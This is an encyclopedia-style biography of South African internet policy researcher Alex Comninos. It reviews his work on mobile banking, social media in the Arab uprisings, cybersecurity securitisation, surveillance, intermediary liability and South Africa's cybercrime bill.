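# Alex Comninos: South African researcher on internet policy, human rights and AI

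## Education, posts and affiliations

Alex Comninos is a South African researcher who works on internet policy and human rights. He has published on mobile banking, social media in protests and wars, cybersecurity, the legal liability of internet companies and, in 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) in developing countries. Most of this work falls under internet governance, the rules, standards and decision processes that shape how people run and use the internet. He has done much of it for civil society, the organisations and people outside government and business, such as rights groups and research non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

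### The organisations around him

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) has published more of his papers than any other publisher. It is an international non-profit network founded in 1990, and APC (2019) gives its aim as affordable access for everyone to a free and open internet. It began admitting individuals in 2012, when seven joined. It had 28 individual members by December 2017, according to its *Individual member highlights*, and reported 35 individual members and 58 organisations in its annual report for 2018.

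Research ICT Africa is a research institute in Cape Town that collects its own data on how people in Africa use phones and the internet ("ICT" stands for information and communication technology). Its household surveys date back to at least 2007. It has since added AI to its work, and in 2025 it published a survey report on digital access in Tanzania and policy briefs on AI security and media oversight of AI.

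Comninos has twice written for Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), a yearly report that APC publishes with the Dutch development organisation Hivos. Each edition has a theme and combines essays with country reports. The 2011 edition, on internet rights and democratisation, covered countries ranging from Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, with their extensive controls on speech, to the relatively open Argentina and South Africa.

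The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy without taking binding decisions. Smaller national and regional forums feed into it. In 2018 APC helped 30 civil society actors and activists take part in the global, regional or national forums. Comninos is an alumnus of a training course, the African School on Internet Governance, though his biography does not give the year. At the sixth school, in Zanzibar in October 2018, APC had 34 fellows work on a real policy problem until they could agree on a solution or a statement.

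### Cape Town and the mobile banking research

Comninos has a master's degree (MSocSci) in international relations from the University of Cape Town. The degree appears in almost every version of his biography, always without a year. These biographies are the main evidence for his career. They are short notes of the kind that authors usually supply themselves, so they are good evidence of how he described himself at a given time but not independent confirmation.

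Comninos's earliest dated post was at Research ICT Africa, where he was researcher and network coordinator in 2008-2009. One paper from that time, *Airtime to cash* (Comninos, Esselaar and colleagues, 2009), survives in a university repository. *Airtime to cash* was based on the observation that many more people across Africa had a mobile phone than a bank account. Banks offered phone services as an extra for existing account holders. Comninos and his three co-authors asked why a bank account should not instead be added to a customer's existing phone number.

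They discussed two ways of doing this. The first used airtime, the prepaid credit that people buy to make calls. People could transfer money by sending airtime to someone who could turn it back into cash, as many parts of Africa were already doing. The second was a "mobile wallet", a virtual account linked to the SIM card, which would allow full banking services. They used Research ICT Africa's 2007/8 household survey to find out how many people already paid with airtime and how many might want banking by phone, so the paper very likely grew out of his job there. They also looked at the regulatory obstacles and at how banks and mobile operators might cooperate.

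### Doctoral research at Giessen

By 2011 Comninos was a doctoral candidate in the Department of Geography at Justus Liebig University Giessen, in Germany. He gave that affiliation in his GISWatch chapter on the Arab protests, *E-revolutions and cyber crackdowns*. He also held a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), according to the author notes in two of his APC papers, *Freedom of peaceful assembly and freedom of association and the internet* (no earlier than June 2012, the date of a news story it cites) and *A cyber security agenda for civil society* (2013).

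Comninos gives the subject of his dissertation, which those notes omit, in *Preliminary Comments on the South Africa Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill*, a submission to the South African government about a draft cybercrime law. He calls himself a "Political Scientist and Geographer, who studies political violence" and says his dissertation is about the role of user-generated content in the Syrian civil conflict. He mentioned it because the draft prohibited people from spreading messages that promote hatred or violence, and he often had to look at such material for his research.

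User-generated content means text, images and video that ordinary users publish online, mostly through social networks. In *The Role of Social Media and User-generated Content in Post-Conflict Peacebuilding*, Comninos (2013) uses the OECD's more exact definition, which requires that the content be publicly available on the internet, involve some creative effort and be made outside professional routines. He distinguishes it from "social media", by which he means the channels, since these can also carry professional work such as newspaper articles.

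He then distinguished two ways content reaches an audience: aggregation, where search engines and other automated systems gather material by keyword and similar signals, and curation, where people choose what to pass on. Editors used to do the choosing, but now anyone with a Twitter or Facebook account does some of it. He thought far more people curate content than create it, so a study of wartime video has to include the people who forward the clips as well as those who film them.

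In the 2011 GISWatch chapter, Comninos noted that Syria was almost completely closed to international journalists, so phone videos had become one of the few ways to report on the protests. But such material could be false. A well-known "lesbian Syrian blogger" turned out to be a married American man, and the hoax fed rumours of foreign interference that the Syrian government was spreading.

By 2013 his examples were grimmer and included a video of an opposition fighter mutilating the body of a government soldier. The fighter said he did this because he had found phone footage on captured or dead soldiers that showed them raping women. Both papers cover more than Syria, and these passages are at best a guide to the questions behind the dissertation.

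It is unclear whether Comninos completed the doctorate. The notes up to 2013 and the cybercrime submission call him a doctoral student or candidate. His later profiles at APC and Research ICT Africa put only the master's degree after his name, which might mean that he had not finished, that he had stopped, or that nobody had updated the text. No thesis or record of the degree has been found.

### Work for APC and other clients

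Comninos wrote for APC throughout these years. Besides the papers on assembly and cybersecurity, APC published his report on the liability of internet companies in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda in October 2012. A map of South African ICT policy, which he wrote with Jane Duncan, Alan Finlay, Alexandra Groome and Anriette Esterhuysen, then APC's executive director, followed in May 2014. He later became an individual member of APC. His entry in its *Freedom of expression* listing is dated 28 March 2018, but that may be when the entry went online, and he may have joined somewhat earlier.

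The World Bank is the only other client for which a named publication exists. Comninos wrote the 2013 peacebuilding paper for the Bank's Transitional Demobilization and Reintegration Program. In it, he examined whether social media could be useful to demobilisation programmes, which help former fighters return to civilian life. The catalogue EconPapers lists the author as Alexis Comninos.

His answer was cautious. He found that most existing research dealt with the time just before, during or just after violence, when technology is useful because it is fast. Crisis-mapping software, for instance, can collect text messages about attacks and show where help must go. Speed matters much less after a peace agreement, when the work is to remove the causes of the conflict. Comninos also thought the former British prime minister Gordon Brown was probably wrong to say that a genocide like Rwanda's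 could not happen again because word would get out too quickly. Radio had helped to organise the killing in Rwanda, and text messages had inflamed the violence after Kenya's election. He cited Kony 2012, a hugely popular online campaign against a Ugandan warlord, as a sign of how narrow and unpredictable public attention can be.

In his view, the enthusiasts and the pessimists both make the mistake of technological determinism, the belief that a technology's nature determines its effect on a society. He would look first at the local setting, and his advice to the programme follows from that. For example, giving phones to former fighters could cause resentment among neighbours who already see them as paid for having fought. He argued that it would be better to use what people in the area already have, including radio and old phones that can only call and text. He also wanted rules on data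 protection, because people who report violence by phone may be risking their lives.

The staff page at Research ICT Africa is the only source for Comninos's remaining five clients, and it doesn't give dates or say what he did for them. Two are South African NGOs. The African Centre for the Constructive Resolution of Disputes (ACCORD) works on conflicts across the continent, as its *Alternative Dispute Resolution and Peace Studies in Africa* (2023) explains. SANGONeT was an internet provider and training institution for civil society, labour and community groups, and Esterhuysen ran it before moving to APC, according to GISWatch's *Anriette Esterhuysen* profile. The other three are Global Partners Digital, a British organisation for human rights online; NEPAD, the African Union's development programme; and OSCE/ODIHR, the office for democracy and human rights of the Organization for Security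 and Co-operation in Europe.

The page gives more detail on two projects that compare internet freedom across countries or companies. Comninos was the South Africa analyst for *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly study by the American organisation Freedom House. The page doesn't specify which edition he worked on, but *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013) describes the method. For that edition, which covered 60 countries, more than 60 researchers examined the laws and practices that affect digital media, and nearly all of them lived in the country they assessed.

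For Ranking Digital Rights he was a "jurisdictional analyst" on MTN, the South African mobile operator. The title suggests that he dealt with the law in the company's home country. The project grades technology and telecom companies on their privacy and freedom of expression policies. It does not check whether they follow these policies, as New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Spotlights Corporate Practices Around Privacy, Freedom of Expression* acknowledges. At the time, the project was part of the Open Technology Institute in Washington, which is also on his client list, so the two entries may well refer to the same job. MTN has remained in the index, and Ranking Digital Rights (2026) moved it from sixth place to second among twelve telecom companies.

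### Return to Research ICT Africa

Comninos returned to Research ICT Africa about ten years after leaving. His 2019 GISWatch chapter on AI gives the institute as his affiliation. The institute's staff page lists him as a researcher on "Africa's readiness to beneficially use artificial intelligence" and links him to a working group on AI at the Internet Governance Forum.

AI seems to have been a new subject for him. His member profile in APC's *South Africa* section lists freedom of assembly online, cybersecurity, the liability of internet companies, mobile banking and African political economy. The staff page has nearly the same list, with AI added at the front. If the profile was written when his member entry went up, the change came in 2018 or 2019.

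Some of the training on the staff page has little to do with internet policy. He took part in Managing Global Governance, a German programme for young professionals, and in a course for international diplomats at the German foreign ministry. He also has an entry-level certificate in Amazon's cloud services. He belonged to the Kenyan ICT Action Network, made a podcast called CYBERnyama and worked with VOUS.AI, an interdisciplinary research unit.

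The page describes all of this in the present tense but is undated, so it cannot show that Comninos still works at the institute. The APC profile lists no employer, and no dated record of a post between 2020 and 2026 was found.

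## Papers on protest, surveillance and cybersecurity, 2011-2014

Between 2011 and 2014 Comninos wrote four papers on how governments and their critics use the internet against each other. The two from 2011 are versions of one study of the Arab uprisings. APC published the longer version in June, and that year's GISWatch included a shorter one with some new cases. He then wrote about cybersecurity in a 2013 paper for APC and a 2014 GISWatch chapter. All four are desk studies based largely on press reports, blogs and other people's research, and none measures an effect.

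### Social media in the Arab uprisings

In *Twitter revolutions and cyber crackdowns*, Comninos (2011) asked whether it was right to call the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt "Twitter revolutions" or "Facebook revolutions", as many commentators did. Commentators had already used such names for protests in Moldova and Iran in 2009.

Comninos first looked at how many people could have taken part online. In 2009 Tunisia had 34.1 internet users per 100 inhabitants and Egypt had 24.3. Only 16% of Tunisians and 7% of Egyptians used Facebook. Among the Arab countries in his table, Facebook was most popular in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Lebanon, and of these only Bahrain had significant protests. Libya, which had an uprising, had 5.5 internet users per 100 people. He concluded that internet access and unrest do not necessarily go together. He also warned against assuming that online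 posts represented the demonstrators' views, because the people who wrote them were more urban, richer and more literate than most.

These figures are good evidence against the claim that Facebook causes revolutions, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that a small connected group can start a protest that others join. Comninos himself thought something like the second had happened, with social media giving the protests their first momentum and protesters then drawing in other people on the streets. But he thought the causes were decades of repression, political and economic exclusion, decaying state institutions and soaring food prices.

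Social media contributed mainly by carrying news. In December 2010 Mohammed Bouazizi, a vegetable seller in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after repeated police harassment. Television and newspapers were slow to report it. The Tunisian internet filter blocked YouTube but not Facebook, so the story spread on Facebook. In Egypt, Facebook groups called for the protests of 25 January 2011, while organisers also relied on word of mouth, photocopied flyers and a plan they emailed. In the GISWatch version, Comninos added that the plan included a warning not to share it on Twitter or Facebook, because the Interior Ministry was watching both.

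Comninos concluded that social media had been important but not necessarily decisive. That seems fair, though he had no survey of protesters to show how many came because of something they saw online.

### The same tools in government hands

Tunisia's government stole passwords for Facebook, Twitter and email accounts by inserting code into the pages before they reached users. In Sudan the authorities read the Facebook pages that announced protests, and many demonstrators arrived to find the police waiting. Police in Azerbaijan arrested Jabbar Savalan, a 20-year-old activist, on a drugs charge. His supporters believed he was really arrested for using Facebook to call for Egypt-style protests.

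Egypt cut almost all internet access from the night of 27 January until 2 February (both papers give the first month as April, evidently by mistake). When the connection returned, security forces arrested bloggers and people who had publicised the protests. Many people in Tahrir Square had left traces online and stayed because they feared arrest if they went home. Comninos took this as a sign that a crackdown can strengthen a revolt. His reading is plausible, but it relies on posts by people in the square, a kind of source he had told readers to treat with care.

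The GISWatch version also has examples from democracies. After unrest in Britain, the government asked the maker of BlackBerry phones for encryption keys so it could read users' messages. San Francisco's transit authority shut off mobile phone access in its stations because of a planned protest against a killing by its police.

In 2010 Facebook closed "We are all Khaled Said", a page later used to help call the January protests, because its founder had used a false name. Comninos therefore advised activists to keep copies of what they posted and to consider networks such as Diaspora, where users can host their own accounts. He also recommended encrypted connections and Tor, a tool that hides internet users' identities and locations.

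He was less sure about anonymity. It protects activists, but it also helps governments and companies with "astroturfing", the use of fake accounts to imitate a popular movement. The hacker collective Anonymous said it had found evidence of advanced software for this purpose, allegedly commissioned by the US Air Force. In the APC version, Comninos worried about the consequences of combining such software with artificial intelligence, a remark he left out of the GISWatch version. The Air Force's request, which he quoted in 2013, was for something more modest, 50 licences with ten fake people each, all run by human operators.

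### Securitisation

*A cyber security agenda for civil society*, the 2013 APC paper, begins with the problem of defining "cybersecurity". "Information security" is generally understood to mean keeping information confidential, intact and available. Policymakers prefer "cybersecurity", but Comninos found little agreement on what that term means. The definition used by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, includes the "cyber environment" and "user's assets", which could cover almost anything people do online.

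He thought the history of the word "security" showed why the definition of cybersecurity matters. After the Cold War, governments and academics widened its meaning from armies and borders to include food, the economy and the climate. This gave states more occasions to use force, surveillance and other exceptional powers. In the same way, a wide definition of cybersecurity puts more internet issues on the agenda of the military and the intelligence agencies.

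The next step in the argument is securitisation, an idea Comninos took from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. It means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies emergency measures outside normal politics. This succeeds only if a significant audience accepts the claim. Emergency action then follows, and relations change among the groups that used to deal with the issue. Civil society had won a place in internet governance alongside governments and companies, but it can lose that place if an issue moves to national security bodies.

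Hansen and Nissenbaum had already applied securitisation theory to cybersecurity in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). Comninos's main contribution was to use the theory to warn campaigners against calling their own cause a security issue.

The last step is the weakest, because Comninos wrote that civil society "may be marginalised" but did not follow any single issue from an open forum into a closed one. Later APC work gives him some support. In *A rights-based approach to cybersecurity*, Brown and Esterhuysen (2018) reported that governments dominated international talks on cyber norms and that most of these talks were hard for civil society to enter. In *Putting cybersecurity on the rights track*, Esterhuysen reported that most of the 22 members and partners APC surveyed in 2019 said cybersecurity processes in their countries did not include all the groups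 concerned. But the respondents were few and likely to notice their own exclusion. It is also possible that security policy had always been closed to civil society, in which case securitisation did not cause the exclusion.

Comninos's main example of fear influencing policy is the claim that hackers caused blackouts in Brazil. President Barack Obama had said that cyberattacks abroad had "plunged entire cities into darkness", without naming a country. The American television programme *60 Minutes* cited unnamed intelligence sources who said hackers had attacked Brazil in 2005 and 2007. Comninos wrote that the electricity regulator had instead traced the blackouts to soot on insulators. Information Age reported that a Brazilian government investigation had attributed the 2007 blackout to dust and soot.

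His other piece of evidence, a leaked US embassy cable, is about a different blackout, in November 2009, when short circuits disabled all three lines into São Paulo within milliseconds (Krebs on Security, 2010). The case against the 2007 story therefore rests on the Brazilian authorities' account, and they would have been reluctant to admit a successful attack.

The cable does help his argument in a way he didn't mention, because the diplomats' response is closer to securitisation than anything in the *60 Minutes* story. They accepted that hackers had probably not caused the 2009 blackout, but still called it "an excellent occasion" to promote a military agreement on information security.

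Others made this complaint too. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, Brito and Watkins (2011) had criticised alarmist talk in Washington about cyberthreats. In *Cyber Security, Cyber Surveillance and Online Human Rights*, Kovacs and Hawtin (2013) warned that stories of cyber war were encouraging people to give up civil liberties to feel safer.

### Insecure software

Comninos told APC's Shawna Finnegan that the main problem was the source code of the software people use every day, rather than terrorists or foreign spies. A vulnerability is a software error that lets someone access, change or block data without authorization. An attacker who finds one can write an "exploit", a program or set of commands that takes advantage of it. Developers had become better at finding and repairing such errors, but they were also writing more code, so the total kept growing. Comninos took this last claim from a talk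 by the security specialist Gary McGraw and gave no figures for it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, often because the developer doesn't know about it. The name means that the developer has had "zero days" to repair it. Someone who discovers one can report it or sell it to a government or a criminal, and Comninos described a growing, unregulated market. Better reporting is needed to deal with zero-days. A forever-day is a known vulnerability that stays open for years because the developer is slow to fix it or never does. In 2014 Comninos extended the term to errors for which a fix exists but most users have not installed it. Dealing with forever-days usually takes maintenance and money.

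Stuxnet, malware allegedly made by the United States and Israel, used four zero-days and some well-documented weaknesses in Siemens industrial controllers to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Similar controllers run power plants and factories worldwide. The operators of these plants and factories buy equipment to last many years and often cannot afford to update it regularly.

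Stuxnet is an awkward example for Comninos, though. The attack needed the vulnerabilities, but also somebody, very likely a state, with the means and motive to carry it out. Better software may well be the best defence, but state attackers are still part of the problem.

Microsoft stopped regular security updates for Windows XP in 2014, when the system was 13 years old and still ran on more than 18% of desktop computers. Any vulnerability found afterwards would remain unpatched on most of those machines. But XP was familiar and ran on old hardware, so people and organisations with little money had good reasons to keep it. The British and Dutch governments could afford to pay Microsoft for private updates.

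In his 2013 recommendations, Comninos wanted civil society to decide case by case whether an issue belongs on the national security agenda. It should ask whether the issue is serious enough, whether another body already deals with it, and whether campaigners would gain or lose influence. He accepted that some issues may need securitising. He also wanted civil society to:

- demand a part in writing cybersecurity policy, and use existing forums such as the Internet Governance Forum instead of new bodies that deal only with security;
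- insist on evidence when policymakers claim that an attack has happened;
- make sure that policy protects women who defend human rights and addresses violence against women.

On software, he suggested rewards for researchers who report zero-days, and thought governments should consider regulating the trade.

In the interview with Finnegan, he was less certain about his own field of peacebuilding. He wanted agencies to share social media data for conflict prevention as soon as possible, because lives depended on it. He then asked, without offering an answer, what kind of world this would lead to if it worked, with governments, NGOs and contractors routinely searching people's posts for signs of trouble.

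### After Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Comninos and Gareth Seneque, a computer systems specialist, discussed them in their 2014 GISWatch paper, *Cyber security, civil society and vulnerability in an age of communications surveillance*.

Comninos had written in 2013 that intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest, since they don't want the people they spy on to have secure networks. He now had evidence of this at the NSA, which has one mandate to protect communications and another to intercept them. Under a programme called BULLRUN, the agency worked, in its own words, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". It also placed backdoors, or secret entry points, in internet routers and promoted weak encryption standards. Criminals who find these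 weaknesses can use them too, so the agency was making everyone less secure, including the Americans it was supposed to protect.

The 2013 paper called for civilian and parliamentary oversight of intelligence agencies. Comninos and Seneque later argued that an agency responsible for both intelligence and cybersecurity cannot provide citizens with cybersecurity at all. They did not examine whether giving the two jobs to separate agencies would solve the problem. They did not trust companies to provide cybersecurity either, quoting Vint Cerf of Google, who said in 2011 that the company could not choose which advertisements to show if everything were encrypted.

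Their other new argument is that encryption makes bulk surveillance more expensive. Bulk surveillance is cheap when most messages are readable. If most people use encryption, an agency has to capture, store and process more data, and may have to concentrate on particular suspects. They gave no figures for the cost. They admitted that encryption doesn't hide who is writing to whom, and that it is always easier to hack a person than to break the code. They did not discuss the side effect that agencies that must break into individual devices have more reason to buy and hoard zero-days.

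The Heartbleed vulnerability was an error in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts connections to websites, and it left about two-thirds of the web open to eavesdropping. OpenSSL is open source, so anyone can read its code, but the project had too little money and too few reviewers, and nobody noticed the error for two years. Comninos and Seneque still recommended open-source software, for example to replace Windows XP on old computers, but they wanted more investment in checking it. They also supported "bug bounties", rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. They argued that when governments and companies share information about cyberthreats, the information should be about vulnerabilities, not users' private lives.

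### Balancing rights, and the role of the state

In 2013 Comninos wrote that measures for security, openness and privacy can sometimes work against each other, and that civil society should balance them. By 2019 APC was calling the "balance" between rights and security a myth. APC explained on its project page that protecting users, their data and their communications is the main way to improve security for everyone. Comninos was lead researcher for the project's report, which APC published in 2020, but Esterhuysen wrote the final text, so the description of balance as a myth may not be his. The Canadian government took a similar view to APC's in the Freedom Online Coalition's *Four common myths about human rights and security in cyberspace*, arguing that people cannot exercise their rights without security.

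The two positions are closer than they sound. Comninos had already asked for the security of users as well as states, and had said that civil society needs secure communications. The later position is a good argument against encryption backdoors, which harm both privacy and security. But its strength comes partly from defining security as the safety of users, and users' interests can still conflict. Anonymity that protects an activist also protects a person who harasses her, and in such cases "balance" still seems the better word.

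The 2020 report also returned to securitisation, which campaigners in Kenya and South Korea resisted. Campaigners in Bangladesh instead presented online violence against women as a cybersecurity issue to get the state's attention. Esterhuysen counted this as a useful securitisation, but the campaign consisted of workshops, consultations and contact with a government help desk. It involved no emergency measures, so it looks more like ordinary lobbying.

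A harder objection is that some infrastructure may need the state to defend it. The threat to power grids is real, as the World Economic Forum's *Iberian blackout* points out, even though the story about Brazil was false. Most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity on 28 April 2025, and claims about the cause were spreading within a day, according to Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia's blackout* (2025). A cyberattack did not cause that blackout, but a power company cannot spy on a foreign army or deter it. Brown and Esterhuysen accepted that states are responsible for their citizens' security, including national security, and called on governments to invest more in cyber defence.

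Comninos and Seneque argued that grids should be protected by software updates rather than by the military. They wanted operators to move to supported systems immediately, or to put the old ones behind a firewall or take them off the internet. This is sensible advice, but they had also written that operators usually can't afford regular updates. Somebody has to pay for the updates or make them compulsory, and the state is the obvious candidate. They relied on the state themselves when they called for strong data protection rules and possible regulation of zero-days. Their objection is to military and intelligence agencies being in charge rather than to any state role, but they did not say which public body should take over.

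## Legal analysis of online liability and cybercrime in South Africa

Comninos's legal work examines when a company should be liable for what its users publish, and what people may do with software and data without committing a crime. His degree is in international relations, and he relied on other people's studies for much of the legal reasoning, including a master's thesis by Neil Dominic O'Brien.

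### Why liability affects speech

An internet intermediary is a company or service that carries, hosts or indexes other people's content, such as an internet provider or a social network. Intermediary liability is its legal responsibility for what its users publish or do. A website can be both publisher and intermediary. For example, a blogger publishes her own posts but is an intermediary for her readers' comments.

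Someone who objects to a post often finds it easier to pursue the intermediary than the author. The intermediary is usually a company, which is easier to identify, has more money to pay damages and may need a government licence. It also has little to gain from any single post. If a court can punish it for leaving a post up, but nobody can punish it for taking the post down, it has good reason to remove anything doubtful, including lawful posts. Companies then decide, without a trial, what people may say. A government can also use this liability to censor people indirectly, while the companies bear the costs and the users' anger.

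A safe harbour is a legal protection from intermediary liability that applies under set conditions. Usually the intermediary must handle the content automatically, must not know that it is unlawful, and must remove it after a valid complaint.

### The two papers of October 2012

Comninos compared the law in four countries in *The liability of internet intermediaries in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda* (2012). He covered South Africa in more detail in *Intermediary liability in South Africa* (2012). APC commissioned both papers, with support from Google and the Open Society Foundation.

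Google had an interest in the subject because it ran a search engine and owned YouTube, and Comninos listed both kinds of service as intermediaries that needed protection. The papers disclose the funding, and readers can check his account of the statutes. The funding matters more for his claim that e-commerce would "grind to a halt" if intermediaries had unlimited liability. He gave no figures for this and drew much of his case for protection from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. But he also wanted users to have a right to contest removals, which would make more work for companies like Google.

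Researchers in each country studied its laws and debates, and Comninos used their findings to compare the countries. He called the study exploratory because he had found little earlier research comparing African countries. Neither paper counts the lawful posts that companies removed, so both are better evidence of the risks companies faced than of how often companies censored users.

Only South Africa and Uganda had clear safe harbours, adopted in 2002 and 2011 respectively. Kenya had dropped a 2007 bill that would have created one, and Nigeria was still discussing protection in a copyright bill. Comninos found little evidence that any of the four governments was using intermediary liability as a coherent strategy to censor the internet.

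Comninos also found a Kenyan measure that required companies to censor messages. In September 2012, six months before an election, Kenya's communications regulator issued guidelines on bulk political text messages. Mobile operators had 18 hours to approve or refuse each message, and the banned content included "misleading" and "confusing" language. The operators were not liable for the messages' content, so a safe harbour alone would not have prevented this censorship.

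Comninos recommended safe harbours in all four countries. He wanted them to cover internet cafes, bloggers and text message services as well as large companies, and he wanted fair takedown procedures that let the author respond. He also opposed a proposal in an official South African review to cut off internet access for people who repeatedly infringe copyright. He thought this was a disproportionate penalty for a civil offence, and that an internet cafe could lose its connection because of a customer's downloads.

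### Who qualifies for South Africa's safe harbour

The Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 (the ECT Act) protects "service providers" when they carry data, store temporary copies to speed up delivery, host content or link to it. They have no general duty to monitor what they carry or store. But a provider qualifies for this protection only if it belongs to an industry body that the communications minister has recognised and follows that body's code of conduct.

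Because of this condition, nobody had the protection for seven years. The government did not publish its guidelines for recognising industry bodies until December 2006, and the minister recognised the first body, the Internet Service Providers' Association (ISPA), in May 2009. ISPA was still the only recognised body when Comninos wrote, so the safe harbour covered only its 160 members. MTN was the only major mobile operator among them.

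Comninos thought the law should protect intermediaries based on what they do, whether or not they belong to an association. Bloggers and small companies could in theory form their own association, but few would have the time or money. ISPA's long wait for recognition supports his view. A 2012 bill to amend the ECT Act would have made recognition easier by granting it to a qualifying body if the minister had not objected within 12 months.

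### Removal without a hearing

Section 77 of the ECT Act sets out the takedown procedure. Anyone can send a written notice asking a provider to remove material they believe is unlawful. ISPA receives these notices for most of its members. It checks that the member hosts the material and could do what the complainant asks, but does not assess the legal claim. It then forwards the notice to the member, who decides whether to remove the material (ISPA, 2017).

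A provider that removes the material is not liable even if the complaint was baseless. If it refuses, it risks losing its safe harbour and may have to defend its decision in court.

In an interview with APCNews about two years after the papers, Comninos gave the example of someone who wants a post about himself removed but has no legitimate reason. He complains to the provider, which discusses the matter with him and takes down the post. The provider has no duty to inform the author, who gets no chance to reply and cannot appeal within the procedure. The author can still go to court, but first has to notice that the post is gone and find out why.

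Under the ECT Act, complainants who knowingly misrepresent the facts are liable for damages. But this safeguard depends on someone discovering the misrepresentation, and the author, who is most likely to do so, may never hear of the complaint.

The available figures don't show how often this happens. In an undated press release, ISPA reported that only a third of the notices it received were about content on its members' systems, and that 96% of the notices it accepted led to removal. The rate could be this high because providers were too cautious to refuse, or because nearly all the accepted complaints were justified.

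The music industry hardly used the takedown procedure, though it might have been expected to send many notices. The Recording Industry of South Africa had sent none since 2008, and the South African Music Rights Organisation had never sent any. Comninos wanted both organisations to use the procedure more, so he was not against takedowns as such.

The government had already accepted part of his criticism. In the notes to the 2012 amendment bill, the minister agreed that a takedown procedure should include a right of reply. But the bill still gave the content's author no say. It gave the provider ten working days to respond to a first notice, and if a second notice followed, the provider had to comply or face liability.

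### Rens's doubt about liability

Andrew Rens, who had written about the 2012 bill and joined Comninos in the APC interview, questioned whether providers needed a safe harbour for much of what they wanted protection from. South African law defined "indirect" copyright infringement much more narrowly than United States law, as a short list of specific acts, and no South African court had held an internet provider liable. Rens thought the constitutional right to freedom of expression might even rule out such liability, though no court had decided the question.

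If Rens was right, providers were removing posts in return for protection that they might not need. Comninos had noted that no reported South African decision had established liability for contributing to someone else's copyright infringement. But a provider cannot be sure of winning the first case, and removing a post takes almost no effort, so uncertainty about the law may affect speech much as liability would. Rens proposed an organisation that would take such cases to court, like the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in the United States.

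### Comments on the 2015 cybercrime bill

Comninos's comments on the draft Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill are undated, but they can be dated to 2015 from other documents. The government published the draft that August and invited comments by 30 November, according to *R2K submission on draft Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill* (2015) by the Right2Know Campaign, a South African group that campaigns for access to information. Comninos asked for more time, so he wrote before the deadline. He also referred to criticism from Right2Know, APC and the EFF, so he probably wrote towards the end of the period.

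His most detailed objections were about security research. Security professionals use penetration-testing tools to attack networks, with the owners' permission, and find vulnerabilities before criminals do. Comninos wrote that clause 6 would make it illegal to possess such tools, even though the draft listed penetration testing among the tasks of a planned government Cyber Command.

This overstated the main offence, which applied only to people who intended to commit certain crimes, as the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development's *Discussion of the Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill* (2015) explained. But a second offence in the same clause supports his concern. Someone found with a tool would be guilty if there was a "reasonable suspicion" of a criminal purpose and they could not give a "satisfactory account" of why they had it. The clause also covered anything that "can be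 used" for the listed crimes, which could include much ordinary software.

Clause 9 had a similar pair of offences for malware, with no exemption for researchers or journalists who study it. Comninos thought the definition of malware could cover anything that modifies data or a device. His examples included "rooting" an Android phone, which unlocks its system so that the owner can change it. However, the definition covered only things "designed specifically to" cause such changes or other interference. That would exclude many ordinary programs, but perhaps not rooting software, since its purpose is to modify the phone. The main offence also required an intention to cause damage.

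Other clauses restricted what people could read and share:

- **State secrets:** Clause 16 made it a crime to possess or receive classified information. Comninos thought this might even apply to reading leaked documents online, and he wanted a public interest defence for journalists and whistleblowers.
- **Hate speech:** Clause 17, the ban that affected his doctoral research, had no exception for people who share hateful messages to study them, to warn the public or to argue against them. Comninos wanted room for all three.
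- **Copyright:** Clause 20 allowed up to three years in prison for sharing copyrighted works. Comninos objected that it did not distinguish between people who infringe copyright for profit and those who share something with friends.

He also opposed clause 65, which let the President make agreements with foreign states on investigating and prosecuting cybercrime. Judges would have no oversight of these agreements, and the other state might not respect human rights or the rule of law.

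Comninos agreed that South Africa needed a cybercrime law, but he wanted the government to scrap this draft before it reached Parliament because he considered it unworkable for both security and human rights. The clauses on tools and malware would hinder the people who find and repair vulnerabilities, so the bill could make computers less secure. He also objected to how the government had prepared it, because the few official events on cybersecurity policy had left out civil society and the policy framework behind the bill had been secret. He asked for new public consultations and then a new draft.

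His comments do not discuss the bill's duties for internet providers, the part closest to his 2012 papers. In its *Written Submission by the Association for Progressive Communications*, which Esterhuysen signed, APC warned that the bill indirectly made providers responsible for monitoring their customers, which came close to making them liable for what customers did.

### The law Parliament passed

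The government revised the bill instead of starting again. By 2017 it had dropped the clauses on state secrets and the copyright offences, according to the Right2Know Campaign's *R2K submission on the Cybercrimes Bill (2017)*. In October 2018 the justice department presented another version, which removed the cybersecurity provisions and narrowed the rules on "malicious communications", according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies*. The President signed the *Cybercrimes Act, 2020* (2021) on 26 May 2021, and most of it came into force that December.

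The Act addresses much of Comninos's objection about security tools. Using or possessing a tool is a crime only if the purpose is to commit certain other offences. The definition now covers tools "designed or adapted primarily" for such acts, and the offence based on suspicion was dropped. Malware no longer has its own offence or definition, though a malicious program can still count as a tool. The Act has no explicit exemption for security researchers, so their liability still depends on how a court interprets their purpose.

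Parliament kept the "reasonable suspicion" test for two other offences, possessing passwords and possessing unlawfully intercepted data. People who cannot explain why they have such material face up to five years in prison.

The general hate speech offence was also dropped. The Act punishes people who send messages intending to incite violence or damage to property. A researcher who shares a violent clip to study it would not have that intention. The Act has separate offences for threats and for sharing intimate images without consent.

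How the Act affects journalists is less clear. It has no equivalent of the clause on classified information, but anyone who knowingly possesses unlawfully intercepted data faces up to ten years in prison. "Interception" includes copying non-public data so that an outsider can see it, which might cover some leaks. The section has no public interest defence, and a journalist would have to argue that having the data was not unlawful.

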